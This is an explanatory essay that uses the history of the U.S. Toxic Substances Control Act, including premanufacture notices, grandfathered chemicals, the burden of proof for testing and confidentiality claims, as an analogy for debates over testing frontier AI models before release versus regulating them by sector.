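# Regulating a General-Purpose Technology: Chemical Law and Frontier AI

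## Why a technology used everywhere is hard to regulate

Chemical laws govern which substances companies may make and sell, and what safety evidence is required first. The United States passed a general law of this kind, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), in 1976, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers it. The European Union's current law, REACH, dates from 2007. Legislators are now writing comparable laws for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable at a given time. Chemicals and frontier models are both hard to regulate because one company makes the product, thousands of others find uses for it, and harm can occur in a hospital, a workshop or a kitchen, each with a different regulator or none.

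### One solvent, one model and their regulators

Methylene chloride is a colourless liquid that evaporates fast. Furniture restorers strip paint with it, machine shops degrease metal parts with it, and chemical plants use it as a feedstock for products such as the refrigerant HFC-32. American production volume was between 100 and 500 million pounds a year from 2016 to 2019, according to EPA's *Methylene Chloride; Regulation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2023), a proposed rule. About a fifth of the volume served as feedstock, and about 35% went to pharmaceutical uses, which TSCA does not cover. EPA counted 85 deaths from exposure to the solvent between 1980 and 2018, most of them at work.

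Before evaluating methylene chloride, EPA (2018) listed the federal rules that already applied to the solvent. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bans it from cosmetics. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits how much of it workers may breathe. The Consumer Product Safety Commission requires warning labels on certain household products that contain it, and transport rules govern how it is shipped. EPA itself regulates the solvent under several other statutes, as an air pollutant, a discharge into rivers, a contaminant of drinking water and a hazardous waste. Its air standards separately cover at least sixteen kinds of source, including boat building, wood preserving and sewage works.

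These programmes sometimes conflict. In 1994 the EPA office that vets replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals listed methylene chloride as an acceptable substitute in foam-blowing, cleaning solvents, aerosols and adhesives, although the Clean Air Act already classed it as a hazardous air pollutant. The office's job was to compare substitutes, not to decide whether people should be breathing the vapour at all.

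Two agencies can also set different exposure limits for the same worker. OSHA's 1997 limit for methylene chloride is 25 parts per million, averaged over eight hours. EPA proposed 2 parts per million in 2023. OSHA must show, as EPA explained, that a limit is technically and economically feasible, whereas TSCA bars EPA from considering cost when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. EPA also counts self-employed people, whom OSHA's rules don't cover. OSHA's limit is in force for now because a federal appeals court vacated EPA's final rule in September 2026, according to EPA's *Risk Management for Methylene Chloride*.

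Even this many rules leave gaps. The Environmental Defense Fund (2019), a campaign group, pointed out that the federal drinking water law does not cover private wells, which serve about 13 million American households. It also objected that EPA sets air standards for one category of source at a time, so the standards never account for what a person breathes from all of them combined.

A general-purpose AI model spreads in much the same way. Suppose three companies build products on one model, which makes them downstream developers. The first sells hospitals a tool that reads patient records and suggests drug doses, the second sells a programming assistant, and the third runs customer service for retailers. The FDA may oversee the hospital tool if it counts as a medical device. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a retailer whose chatbot misleads customers about refunds. No federal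 agency oversees program code in general. The FDA oversees code for an insulin pump, the road safety regulator oversees code for a car's brakes, and probably nobody oversees code for a payroll system. Now suppose the model tends to state invented facts with confidence. The FDA would see a dosing error, the trade commission would see a false promise of a refund, and the programmers would see a bug, but none of them would necessarily learn that the three problems had a common cause.

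### The 1971 report

Congress faced the chemical version of this problem in the early 1970s. In April 1971 the Council on Environmental Quality, a new advisory body to the President, published its study *Toxic Substances*. A 1977 note in the Columbia Journal of Environmental Law, *The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976*, lists the study's four findings: potentially toxic metals and synthetic compounds were in wide and fast-growing use, many were or might be dangerous, existing laws could not control them, and the government needed a new, comprehensive power to test and regulate them. The Council counted more than 9,000 synthetic compounds in commercial use in quantities above 1,000 pounds, with 300 to 500 new ones arriving every year.

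The argument rested mainly on the third finding. The Council found that laws on pesticides, food and drugs could act on manufacture and distribution, but only for a limited range of substances. Transport laws dealt mainly with spills and accidents in transit. Air and water laws worked on pollutants that came out of a pipe or chimney in fairly large amounts, but were poorly suited to small quantities of a dangerous substance that was also in soil, food and household goods. The Council also wrote that controls on discharges "deal with a problem only after it is manifest".

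The Council's other complaint was that people are exposed to a toxic substance by so many routes that an authority responsible only for air or only for water has trouble considering anyone's total exposure (quoted in Markell (2010), *An Overview of TSCA, its History and Key Underlying Assumptions*). The Environmental Defense Fund made the same complaint about methylene chloride 48 years after the Council did.

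On 8 February, two months before the study appeared, Nixon (1971) had asked in *Special Message to the Congress Proposing the 1971 Environmental Program* for legislation empowering EPA to restrict hazardous substances and prescribe standard tests. Congress went further and added screening of new chemicals before they reached the market, but the two chambers then spent five years disagreeing about how much screening there should be. By 1976 a Senate committee, quoted by Markell, had explained that screening was needed because the laws on air, water, workplaces and consumer products gave no way to discover a new chemical's harmful effects before manufacture began. There was also an economic reason. The Council later observed that a chemical's toxicity often came to light only once jobs and commerce depended on it, and an EPA official told Congress that early warning would spare industry the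 losses of a late withdrawal.

Dow Chemical argued that no new law was needed and submitted a list of 27 existing statutes as support. The list does not really answer the Council's objection, which concerned when the statutes took effect and how little each one covered. Senator John Tunney, a leading sponsor of the bill, also made a weak argument when he told the Senate that environmental contaminants caused 60 to 90 percent of American cancers. Estimates of that kind counted everything except heredity as "environmental", including smoking and diet, so they were poor evidence about industrial chemicals, but the argument about timing does not depend on them.

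### What a test can settle and what depends on the use

Congress wanted upstream regulation, which puts duties on whoever makes a general-purpose product, before it spreads into different uses. Sector regulation puts duties on those who use the product in one field, and that field's regulator sets them. OSHA's limit for methylene chloride and the ban on its use in cosmetics are both sector regulation.

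How much each can do depends on a distinction that toxicologists make. Hazard is the harm a thing can do. Exposure is how much of it reaches people in a given use. Risk depends on both, and a common way to combine them is the hazard quotient:

hazard quotient = exposure ÷ reference safe level

The reference level is the amount that assessors expect people to tolerate without harm. A quotient of 1 or less means exposure stays within that level, and anything above 1 is a warning. (A quotient of 4 does not mean that harm is four times as likely, and for many cancers assessors use a different calculation.)

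Suppose a solvent has a reference level of 20 milligrams per cubic metre of air. In a chemical plant, where the solvent stays inside closed pipes, a worker breathes air containing 10 milligrams per cubic metre, so the quotient is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. Someone using it to strip a bathtub in a small bathroom breathes air containing 80 milligrams per cubic metre, so the quotient is 80 ÷ 20 = 4.

The bottom number in the quotient, the reference level, comes from tests on the substance. One good set of studies serves for every use, so a surprising result affects them all. If new results cut the reference level from 20 to 5, the plant's quotient rises from 0.5 to 2 and the bathroom's from 4 to 16, and the plant no longer looks safe. The top number, the exposure, comes from the use. With the reference level still at 20, a strong fan in the bathroom might cut the exposure there from 80 to 10 and the quotient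 from 4 to 0.5, with no effect on the plant. Finding the 80 required measuring or modeling the air in a bathroom, which toxicology tests don't do.

The same arithmetic shows what the Council meant by total exposure. Suppose a person is exposed to the solvent at work, in a household product and in the air near a factory, with a quotient of 0.5 from each source. Three regulators, each assessing one source, could all find it acceptable, but if the exposures overlap and act on the body in the same way, the person's total is 1.5.

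The distinction between hazard and exposure applies only loosely to AI models. There is no agreed reference safe level for a model, so no quotient can be calculated. Still, some questions are about the model itself, such as whether it can find exploitable flaws in other people's software, and the answers matter for every use. Other questions depend on the setting. For example, whether a wrong drug dose reaches a patient depends on the hospital and on who checks the model's suggestion. A model's hazard is also less fixed than a solvent's. New tools, instructions or further training can change what a model can do after its maker releases it, so part of the hazard, like the exposure, is determined downstream.

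### Who has to prove what

All this assumes that somebody has done the tests. Nobody had done them for most of the chemicals Congress had in mind, and without them the outcome depends on the burden of proof. That burden determines who must produce the data, which for a chemical means paying for studies, who must persuade the agency or court that the data meet the legal standard, and what the law allows while the evidence is missing or inconclusive.

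A law can make one party responsible for producing data on a chemical and another for proving its risk. In *Public Law 94-469* (1976), the text of TSCA, the U.S. Congress declared that those who make and process chemicals should be responsible for developing the data. But EPA had to prove that a chemical already in use posed an unreasonable risk before it could impose restrictions, as Bergeson and Engler (2026), whose firm advises chemical companies, explain in *TSCA Chemical Safety*. They add that under REACH, the manufacturer or importer has to produce data showing that the chemical is safe for its intended uses. Methylene chloride was on sale before TSCA, so it never went through EPA's review of new chemicals.

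When nobody has tested a chemical, the legal default decides whether it can be sold, regardless of how the safety standard is worded. Two countries could both require that no chemical present an unreasonable risk. In the first, a company may sell a chemical unless the agency shows that it fails this standard. In the second, the company must show that the chemical passes before selling it. The two countries would reach the same decision about a chemical with thorough and clear test results, but an untested chemical would go on sale in the first country and not in the second.

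The default also changes what companies do. In the first country, a maker has little to gain from testing, since the chemical is already on sale and a bad result could only end those sales. In the second, it must test the chemical to sell it. But a harmless chemical with small expected sales may never appear there, because the studies would cost more than it could earn.

The bills of the early 1970s differed on how to screen new chemicals. In 1972 the House of Representatives voted to screen only those that EPA had named in advance as likely to be seriously dangerous, so a chemical whose danger nobody had anticipated could have been sold untested. The Senate voted to make manufacturers submit test results for nearly all new chemicals at least 90 days before production. EPA could have treated missing results as grounds for a restriction, but if it did nothing, the chemical could go ahead.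 Only Senator William Spong's proposal would have reversed this default, by requiring EPA to certify that every new chemical had complied with the testing requirements before it went on the market. *The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976* reports that the committee rejected it.

### The two positions on frontier models

Supporters of testing before release hold that the most serious dangers are in the model itself. If a model can help someone break into computer networks or make a weapon, every product built on it may carry that ability, and a regulator of hospitals or banks has no reason to look for it. Only the model's developer knows how it was trained and can examine it fully, while the developers who build on it receive a finished product. Release can also be impossible to undo, especially when a company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it run, for anyone to copy.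 They conclude that the company that stands to profit should produce evidence that the model is safe before releasing it.

Supporters of sector regulation argue that harm comes from what people do with a model. The same system may be suitable for drafting advertisements but unfit for prescribing drugs, so nobody can test whether it is fit without specifying a use. Medical regulators understand treatment safety, road regulators understand crashes, and the laws on fraud, negligence and discrimination apply whatever software a company uses. Supporters also argue that imposing requirements on models themselves would delay thousands of harmless uses to prevent a few dangerous ones, and that the largest developers would find the requirements easiest to meet. They want governments to give existing regulators the staff and technical knowledge to police AI in their own fields.

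## The 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act and new chemicals

TSCA treats a chemical as existing if it is on EPA's inventory of substances in commerce, published in 1979, and as new if it is not. A company must notify EPA before it makes a new chemical, but the Act does not require it to test the chemical first. The first draft of the law did require testing, and much of the five-year dispute in Congress was about whether to put that requirement back.

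### How required testing dropped out of the bill

J. Clarence Davies, a specialist in environmental policy, and Charles Lettow, a lawyer who had worked as a chemical engineer at Dow, drafted the bill at the Council on Environmental Quality. Their draft would have required companies to show that a new chemical met EPA's health and environmental test standards before selling it. The Council sent the draft to other agencies in December 1970. Lawyers at the Department of Commerce, which gave industry a voice in the administration, removed the testing requirement before the bill reached Congress in February 1971. *To Test or Not to Test* (Creager 2021) follows the bill through Congress.

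In July, Senator Spong proposed an amendment to restore the requirement that EPA authorise a new chemical before a company could produce it. The amendment also gave EPA a year to publish standard protocols for detecting effects such as cancer and mutations. Companies would run the tests and could reclaim the cost from a tax on new chemicals. Russell Train, the Council's chairman, opposed the amendment on the administration's behalf, although his own staff had drafted something similar. He said that clearing every new chemical would overburden EPA. C. Boyd Shaffer, speaking for the Manufacturing Chemists Association, told senators that animal tests could delay a product by three to four years and cost $200,000, which would stop smaller companies from innovating. He also said that companies already did a good deal of testing voluntarily.

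The Senate passed the bill in May 1972 largely as Spong had amended it, but the House and Senate could not agree on a final text in that Congress or the next. Davies later thought the bill's breadth had hurt it, because environmental groups preferred to work with the agencies they already knew, which dealt separately with air, water and land.

In July 1975 a scandal revived the bill. Kepone, a pesticide that attacks the nervous system, had poisoned dozens of workers at the Virginia factory that made it. The bill exempted pesticides, so it would have done little about Kepone itself, but the scandal put Congress under pressure to pass something.

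Supporters could now also argue that testing had become cheap. Bruce Ames, of the University of California, Berkeley, had developed a test using salmonella bacteria that cannot make a nutrient they need. If a chemical causes mutations, some of the bacteria exposed to it regain the ability to make the nutrient and grow into visible colonies. Many chemicals that cause mutations also cause cancer. Advocates of screening hoped to run quick tests for genetic damage, called genotoxicity tests, on every chemical and save the slow animal studies for those that tested positive. The Ames test cost $1,000 to $2,000 in 1983, so Shaffer's figures no longer applied to the first round of screening. Chemical companies were already using the test routinely on potential products.

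The chemical industry still did not want a law that required testing. Its representatives worked out the final text with Congress in 1976, and their main concerns were whether the law would require tests, who would run them and whether anyone else would see the results. They later said they had accepted the requirement to notify EPA before manufacturing a new chemical in exchange for lighter reporting. President Ford signed the Act on 11 October 1976. It let EPA order tests, but only by issuing a formal rule supported by findings about risk or exposure. EPA could not order them just because a chemical was new. O'Reilly, an industry lawyer who helped write the provisions, has since called TSCA "a failed statute".

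### The premanufacture notice

A company must file a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it starts making or importing a new chemical. The notice gives:

- the chemical's identity and molecular structure
- its intended uses and the amount the company expects to make for each
- the by-products
- the number of workers exposed, and for how long
- the method of disposal

The company must also attach any health or environmental test results it has and describe any others it knows of or could reasonably find.

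In January 1979 EPA proposed to decide case by case which tests a company should submit, and to reject any notice that lacked required information. Etcyl Blair of Dow told a congressional hearing that the Act did not require manufacturers to perform particular tests. He was right about the Act's text, and by 1982 EPA was describing its test protocols as informal guidelines.

After a notice arrives, EPA's scientists check the chemical's identity, the likely exposures, the possible health and environmental effects, and whether the company's sales forecast is believable. They can telephone the company for more information. EPA can extend the review by up to 90 days for good cause, and a company can ask EPA to stop the clock while it gathers data. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Information Content of Premanufacture Notices* (1983), a study for Congress, describes four possible results:

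| What EPA concludes | What happens |
|---|---|
| It has no finding of unreasonable risk | Production can begin when the review period ends |
| The uses in the notice are acceptable, but other uses might not be | EPA can issue a significant new use rule, which requires another notice before anyone makes the chemical for those uses |
| There is too little information to judge, and the chemical either may present an unreasonable risk or will involve large quantities and substantial exposure | EPA can restrict or ban the chemical until the company supplies the information |
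| The chemical will present an unreasonable risk | EPA must act against the risk, by restrictions or a ban |

One company, for example, developed a chemical for commercial cleaning compounds. EPA was willing to let professional cleaners use it but worried about use at home. The company agreed to an order requiring more toxicity data before any new use, and EPA announced a rule covering consumer products.

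If EPA does nothing, the company can go ahead. It tells EPA when production starts, and EPA adds the chemical to the inventory. The substance then counts as an existing chemical, so other companies can make it without filing a notice. The first company can also make much more of it or sell it for different purposes, unless EPA has issued a significant new use rule.

Suppose a company plans to make five tonnes a year of an additive for use inside sealed factory equipment, and EPA clears it because hardly anyone will be exposed. Five years later, the company sells 500 tonnes a year in household cleaners. The hazard is unchanged, but the exposure estimate behind EPA's decision no longer applies, and the Act does not require the company to correct it.

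### Predicting toxicity from molecular structure

EPA has to judge most new chemicals without test results, so it estimates their toxicity from their molecular structure, a method chemists call structure-activity analysis. A reviewer identifies which parts of the molecule are likely to react in the body and looks for tested chemicals with similar parts. The reviewer then considers whether differences in size, shape or electrical charge would change how the body absorbs, breaks down or excretes the new chemical.

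Predicting a chemical's harms from its structure works because certain structures tend to go with certain kinds of harm, but there are exceptions. The Office of Technology Assessment gave the example of 2-acetylaminofluorene, which causes cancer, and 4-acetylaminofluorene, which does not. The two differ only in where a small side chain is attached.

European law required a basic set of tests on new chemicals, so in 1993 EPA and the European Union compared EPA's predictions with the European test results. According to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, the accuracy of the predictions varied by property. EPA was good at identifying chemicals that break down slowly in the environment and worse at identifying those that break down readily, partly because its model and the European test assessed different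 kinds of breakdown.

Physical properties were a particular weakness, according to GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994). One was vapour pressure, which affects how easily a liquid evaporates and therefore how much of it workers breathe. An error in vapour pressure distorts the exposure estimate, even if the toxicity estimate is right.

A 2001 study by the manufacturer PPG Industries tested EPA's predictions for polymers, which are large molecules made of repeating units. The predictions were highly accurate for toxicity to rainbow trout but wrong in about a quarter of cases for effects on algae growth.

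EPA officials told GAO that the models were screening tools for finding chemicals that needed a closer look, and that the models erred on the side of caution. The officials based this on limited validation studies, and nobody had validated the models' overall accuracy for regulatory use. Even a cautious model can miss toxic chemicals. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 new chemicals are seriously toxic, and a model flags 40 of them along with 200 harmless ones. The model raises far more false alarms than it misses toxic chemicals, but the 10 it misses could still go on sale.

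The predictions are probably least reliable for unusual chemicals, because few similar ones have test results. Better models would need more test data, including results showing that a chemical is fairly harmless, but the Act gave EPA no routine way to get that data.

### What the reviews led to

The Office of Technology Assessment read 740 notices, including all those from the programme's first two years. Over 90% gave the chemical's identity, expected production, uses, worker exposure and disposal. About half contained no toxicity data, and only 17% had any test information on cancer, birth defects or mutations, the effects that Congress had singled out for special concern.

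By 2005 companies had submitted 32,000 new chemicals for review, according to GAO. EPA estimated that about 15% of notices included health or safety test data and that most had no test data of any kind. The 15% figure may not be comparable with the much higher figure for 1983, because the earlier study counted a notice if it had even one item on toxicity.

The reviews led to some action on over 3,500 of the 32,000 chemicals, or about 11%:

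- Companies withdrew their notices for over 1,600 chemicals, sometimes after EPA said that it was planning controls.
- EPA issued orders for over 1,200, requiring workplace controls while information was missing, toxicity tests once production reached a certain volume, or both.
- EPA required another notice before significant new uses of about 570.
- EPA restricted four by rules in 1984, because adding nitrites to metalworking fluids that contained them would form a substance that causes cancer in laboratory animals.

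The total of 3,500 therefore overstates how many chemicals EPA restricted. Some companies probably withdrew because EPA's concern was justified, and others because they doubted that sales would cover the cost of tests.

EPA's early reviews caught some dangerous chemicals. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Actions Taken by the Environmental Protection Agency*, a chapter of the 1983 study, describes nine chemicals that companies abandoned after EPA demanded more tests. Six were phthalates, which had come under suspicion after some caused cancer in a National Cancer Institute study, and two were benzidine dyes, which scientists had long linked to cancer in people. In these cases EPA already had evidence about closely related chemicals. Nobody knows how many harmful chemicals passed review because EPA had no such evidence.

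### Confidential data

TSCA let the public see health and safety data on new chemicals, but it also required EPA to protect trade secrets. EPA officials told GAO in 2005 that about 95% of notices contained some information that the company claimed as confidential. This often included the chemical's name, in which case EPA would publish a generic name instead. If a study shows that a compound damages the liver but the public has only a generic name for it, the study is of little use to someone who wants to know whether a particular product contains that compound.

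EPA could share confidential information with other federal agencies and its own contractors, but generally not with state regulators or foreign governments. When Illinois got access to TSCA data on a trial basis, with the cooperation of EPA and the companies, its officials found the toxicity information useful for deciding which substances to include in emergency plans. They also found companies that had apparently reported information to EPA but not to the state, even though state rules required it. Secrecy also hampered work on prediction models, because EPA could not give other countries the confidential test data they needed to help check the models. Canadian law allowed such exchanges if the other government kept the data secret.

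Some secrecy was reasonable. A competitor that knows a chemical's structure and intended use may be able to copy it, and companies would have been less willing to explain their processes if EPA published everything. But EPA accepted a confidentiality claim unless it had time to challenge it. It challenged about 14 a year, and the companies withdrew nearly all of those. The withdrawals suggest that companies had little reason to be careful about what they claimed, though they do not show that most claims were unjustified, because EPA had picked the ones that looked weakest.

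The Act also set no date after which a claim expired. Industry representatives told GAO that they would accept having to renew claims after five years or more. The notices themselves remained hard to get even after the 2016 reform. Schwarz and Denison (2018) complained about this in *EPA is keeping the public in the dark on premanufacture notices*, after trying to get copies from EPA.

### Did companies gain by not testing?

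The U.S. Congress wrote into TSCA that regulation should not "impede unduly" technological innovation, and defenders of the notice system say the system met this goal. For *GAO Sounds Off on Chemical Regulation*, Black (2005) interviewed Charles Auer, who ran EPA's chemicals office. Auer said the information EPA would want on a new chemical would cost about $250,000, and companies would have to spend it before they knew whether anyone would buy the chemical. Michael Walls of the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, said companies had to be ready to supply data on chemicals that were toxic, long-lasting and likely to build up in living things, and that a company would be "remiss" not to provide safety information if people could be exposed.

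Many new chemicals never go into production, which strengthens the argument about cost. GAO found that by September 1983 companies had begun making only 1,124 of the 3,012 chemicals they had notified EPA about, or about 37%, though some of the others may have followed later. At that rate, testing 100 chemicals at Auer's price would cost $25 million, or about $676,000 for each one that went into production. Speed also mattered. Makers of instant film persuaded EPA to exempt certain chemicals because a 90-day wait could make a new film miss the holiday season.

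Karen Florini of the campaign group Environmental Defense, now the Environmental Defense Fund, told Black that it was "scandalous" for new chemicals to reach the market without any actual data. She also said that EPA had no reliable models for many long-term effects other than cancer. The cost argument is much weaker for the Ames test, at $1,000 to $2,000, and most notices did not include even that. Michael Gough, who co-wrote the 1983 study, told senators that he did not think cost was the reason.

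Creager argues that the Act itself discouraged testing. A company was often better off not knowing how a new chemical would do on an Ames test. It gained little from a clean result, because EPA took no action on about nine in ten chemicals anyway. If the result was positive, the company had to send it to EPA. Kevin Gaynor, a legal scholar, pointed out in 1977 that a single positive Ames result might be enough to show that a chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk, which could lead to an order for much more expensive tests.

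That probably explains part of the gap, but companies did not avoid testing altogether. The Office of Technology Assessment found toxicity data more often in notices for consumer products, for chemicals that later went into production, and for chemicals that were not polymers, since polymers are usually less hazardous. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if companies tested where they saw the most reason to worry. Still, about 30% of notices for non-polymer consumer chemicals with planned production above ten tonnes a year had no toxicity data. Some companies may also have run tests without reporting them, which would have been illegal but hard for EPA to detect.

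Drug makers, by comparison, must show that their products are safe before selling them, partly through genetic toxicity tests. In one study that Creager cites, 7% of marketed drugs tested positive for causing mutations, against 20% of commercial chemicals. The researchers credited early screening by drug companies. Drugs and industrial chemicals differ in other ways, so screening may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is consistent with companies dropping bad candidates early when they know they will have to test.

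The European Economic Community took a middle course between testing every new chemical and testing almost none. It required a set of tests before a company could market a new chemical, and more tests as the volume grew, so the largest costs fell on chemicals that were already selling. GAO suggested that the United States make a more modest change by listing reviewed chemicals separately and requiring another notice when a company planned a significant change in production or use. Congress left the Act as it was, and each new chemical still went onto the list of existing chemicals as soon as production began.

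## The 62,000 chemicals already in use

Most of the chemicals on the inventory never went through even the limited review that EPA gave new ones. About 62,000 were already on sale when that review began in 1979, and companies could keep making them without sending EPA a notice or a test result. David Bennett, the lead analyst on GAO's 2005 report, told Black that these chemicals "were just accepted as being okay".

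### How EPA compiled the inventory

EPA issued its reporting rule for the inventory on 23 December 1977, according to its *TSCA Inventory* entry in the federal data catalogue. EPA explains elsewhere that companies then had from January to May 1978 to report chemicals that had been in commerce since January 1975. The 1975 cut-off came from the Act, which excluded any chemical that nobody had made or processed in the three years before the rule took effect.

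According to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, EPA's staff had to invent procedures for naming more than 60,000 substances for the inventory, and the European Union, Canada and Japan later modelled their own inventories on it. GAO dates the revised version of the 1979 inventory to July 1980, but EPA dates it to 1982.

Chemicals were on the list because somebody had already made them commercially, regardless of how toxic they were. If one solvent went on sale in 1976 and an equally harmful one in 1980, only the maker of the 1980 solvent had to send EPA a premanufacture notice.

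The Act grandfathered these chemicals but still applied to them. EPA could order tests on them, restrict or ban them, and go to court over an imminent hazard. Companies had to tell EPA at once if they found evidence of a substantial risk, and keep records of workers' reports of harm for 30 years. But the Act set no deadline for reviewing existing chemicals and no method for choosing which to review first, so any chemical that EPA never reviewed stayed on sale.

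A listing on the inventory did not mean that EPA had approved the chemical, though the two were easy to confuse. The catalogue entry describes the chemicals that EPA adds to the inventory as "previously reviewed and approved". That description is wrong for the original 62,000 and overstated even for new chemicals, most of which went on sale because EPA took no action.

Meanwhile, companies found more uses for the old chemicals. GAO reported in 1994 that a chemical long on the market could have 100 or more uses. The manufacturer sold it to a processor, the processor sold a mixture to its own customers, and some of them used it in ways neither supplier knew about. TSCA gave EPA no authority to collect information from those customers. The added uses also made a restriction harder to justify, because EPA had to weigh a chemical's benefits, the available substitutes and the effect on the economy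 before it could call a risk unreasonable, and a chemical with more uses would usually cost more to restrict.

### Why Congress left them on sale

Cost was the main reason Congress exempted existing uses of existing chemicals from screening. According to GAO, Congress worried about the economic effect of EPA's decisions and wrote the Act on the assumption that companies had a right to sell chemicals until EPA showed that the risks outweighed the costs of a restriction. In 1975 senators put off work on their bill because of doubts about cost. *The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976* describes the compromise that Representative Bob Eckhardt of Texas then offered in the House. EPA would screen every new chemical and every significant new use of an old one, but not mixtures, which limited the number of chemicals involved and the expense to industry. Existing uses needed no screening. Both chambers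 had already voted in 1972 to let EPA restrict old chemicals, and legislators relied on that power to deal with any that proved dangerous.

Senator Nelson of Wisconsin persuaded the Senate to single out polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a family of industrial chemicals, for immediate regulation and an eventual ban. The House added a similar provision, and the final Act required EPA to regulate PCBs.

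The workload was also a problem. EPA reviewed 23,971 new chemicals in the programme's first 15 years or so, about 1,600 a year. At that pace, reviewing the 62,000 would have taken nearly 39 years, and old chemicals take longer to review because they have more uses. If companies had needed a completed review to keep selling, thousands of ordinary products would have disappeared from shops and factories in the meantime.

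That is a good argument for letting old chemicals stay on sale in the meantime, but a much weaker one for having no timetable. *High Hopes, Low Marks* (Denison, 2007) reported that Canada later sorted all 23,000 of its unassessed chemicals and picked out more than 4,300 for further assessment or control. Sorting chemicals is far less work than assessing their risks, and a regulator can use the results to decide where to start.

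### The conditions for ordering tests

Section 4 of TSCA let EPA require companies to test an existing chemical at their own expense. Before doing so, EPA had to make three findings:

1. Either the chemical may present an unreasonable risk, or companies make it in substantial quantities and it reaches the environment in substantial quantities or exposes people to a significant or substantial degree.
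2. The existing data are not enough to determine or predict the chemical's effects.
3. Testing is necessary to produce the missing data.

EPA then had to propose a rule, specify the tests, hear objections in writing and in person, and publish its findings with the final rule. Denison, a scientist at Environmental Defense, adds that EPA had to prepare an economic analysis and get approval from the White House budget office. In 1994 EPA officials told GAO that a test rule could take 24 to 30 months and cost the agency between $68,500 and $234,000. By 2006 they estimated that it could take two to ten years, according to GAO.

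Suppose EPA wanted to know whether an old solvent damaged the liver, and nobody had ever checked. To order a liver study under the first half of finding 1, EPA needed some evidence that the solvent might be dangerous, but the best evidence would come from the study itself. EPA had to know enough to suspect a risk, but not so much that testing was unnecessary. Denison calls this a "Catch 22". The condition was easiest to meet for chemicals that already had a bad reputation and hardest for those that nobody had studied.

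The second half of finding 1 allowed EPA to rely on exposure without evidence of toxicity, but exposure data were scarce too. In 1994 EPA had regular estimates of releases to air, water and land for only about 300 chemicals. Its main source on workers' exposure was a survey from the early 1980s. That survey estimated that 2,398 workers were exposed to 2-mercaptobenzothiazole, a chemical used mainly to make rubber, while a survey from 1972 to 1974 had put the number as high as 558,893. EPA officials did not know why the figures differed, but guessed that the older survey may have counted everyone in the industries that used the chemical, and the newer one only those who handled it.

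EPA could legally order companies to hand over the studies and exposure data in their files, then use those to justify a test rule. Industry representatives told GAO that EPA therefore already had the authority it needed, and EPA tried this approach in 2006. But it required two rules instead of one, and EPA officials said the first alone could take months or years.

### What EPA did with its powers

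By 2006 EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals. It had restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals that were already on sale, and GAO's 1994 report shows how narrow some of those restrictions were:

- PCBs: rules on manufacture, distribution, use and disposal, which the Act itself demanded
- chlorofluorocarbons: a ban on their use in aerosol cans
- dioxin: a ban on one manufacturer's disposal of one type on land
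- asbestos: a phase-out of most uses, which a federal court overturned in 1991
- hexavalent chromium: a ban on its use in the cooling towers of commercial buildings, but not industrial ones

The government controlled more than five dangerous chemicals, but EPA generally preferred to use other laws where it could. It later phased out other uses of chlorofluorocarbons under the Clean Air Act, for example. Still, five was a small total for a law that let EPA control a chemical from production to disposal.

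Even when EPA had data showing that a chemical was harmful, it did not always regulate it. Tests showed that cyclohexanone harmed developing embryos and fetuses in laboratory animals, and more than 839,000 workers were exposed to it. EPA took no regulatory action because officials did not think the risk counted as unreasonable. In 1991, GAO asked EPA to set criteria for deciding when a risk was unreasonable, but officials replied that every case was too different.

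EPA also gave new chemicals priority because their reviews had a 90-day deadline. In 1994 it was reviewing about 100 existing chemicals a year. It considered about 16,000 to be of potential concern because of their structure and production volume, and reviewing those alone would have taken 160 years at that rate.

In January 2009 GAO put EPA's system for assessing and controlling chemicals on its high-risk list of federal programmes that are vulnerable to waste and mismanagement or need a fundamental overhaul. The following month it told Congress that a key reason was the failure to adopt GAO's most important recommendations for getting EPA the information it needed.

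Published figures on existing chemicals often seem to conflict because they cover different sets of chemicals. The inventory, for instance, keeps growing and includes chemicals that companies no longer make. In 2017 and 2018 EPA asked companies which chemicals they had made, imported or processed in the ten years to June 2016. They reported 40,655, according to Cleanfax's *EPA Updates Chemicals List*, a trade press report.

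| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 62,000 | Chemicals on the inventory when EPA began reviewing new ones |
| 72,000 (1994) to more than 86,000 (later) | The original chemicals plus all those added since, whether or not anyone still makes them |
| 40,655 | Chemicals in commerce at some time between 2006 and 2016 |
| About 1,200 | Existing chemicals whose risks EPA had reviewed by 1994, mostly using data that it could already find |
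| 121 | Chemicals covered by test rules in May 1994 |
| About 200 | Chemicals tested under section 4 by 2007, 140 of them by rule and 60 by agreement with the companies |
| Five or nine | Chemicals restricted by rule, leaving out or including four new ones |

These figures also leave out tests that the law did not require. By 1994 companies had volunteered to test 230 chemicals, and universities and other federal agencies had tested some too. Yet when the National Research Council sampled the inventory in 1984, it found no information on health effects for almost 80% of the chemicals.

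### The High Production Volume Challenge

In 1998 EPA set up a voluntary programme, the High Production Volume Challenge, with Environmental Defense and two industry groups, the American Chemistry Council and the American Petroleum Institute. It covered about 2,800 chemicals that companies had made or imported in amounts of at least a million pounds in 1990. An EPA study had found that 43% of these chemicals had no public data in any of six main categories of hazard, and only 7% had data in all six.

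A company that joined agreed to "sponsor" a chemical. It first summarised the existing studies and proposed how to fill the gaps, and EPA and the public had 120 days to comment. The company then did any further work and submitted its final data, which were due by the end of 2004. These data were enough to screen the chemical initially for hazards but not to assess its risks, because companies did not have to report uses or exposure. EPA said it would issue test rules for chemicals that nobody sponsored.

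The programme therefore tested whether companies would supply basic data if EPA did not have to make the section 4 findings first. Companies knew that EPA might order the tests if they refused, so it was not a controlled experiment.

The original list had 2,782 chemicals. EPA removed 425, mostly because production had fallen, and foreign governments took responsibility for 193 others. Companies sponsored 1,899 of the remaining 2,164, or 88%. But by July 2007, two and a half years after the deadline, they had made first submissions for 80% of the sponsored chemicals and final ones for 51%, by Denison's count.

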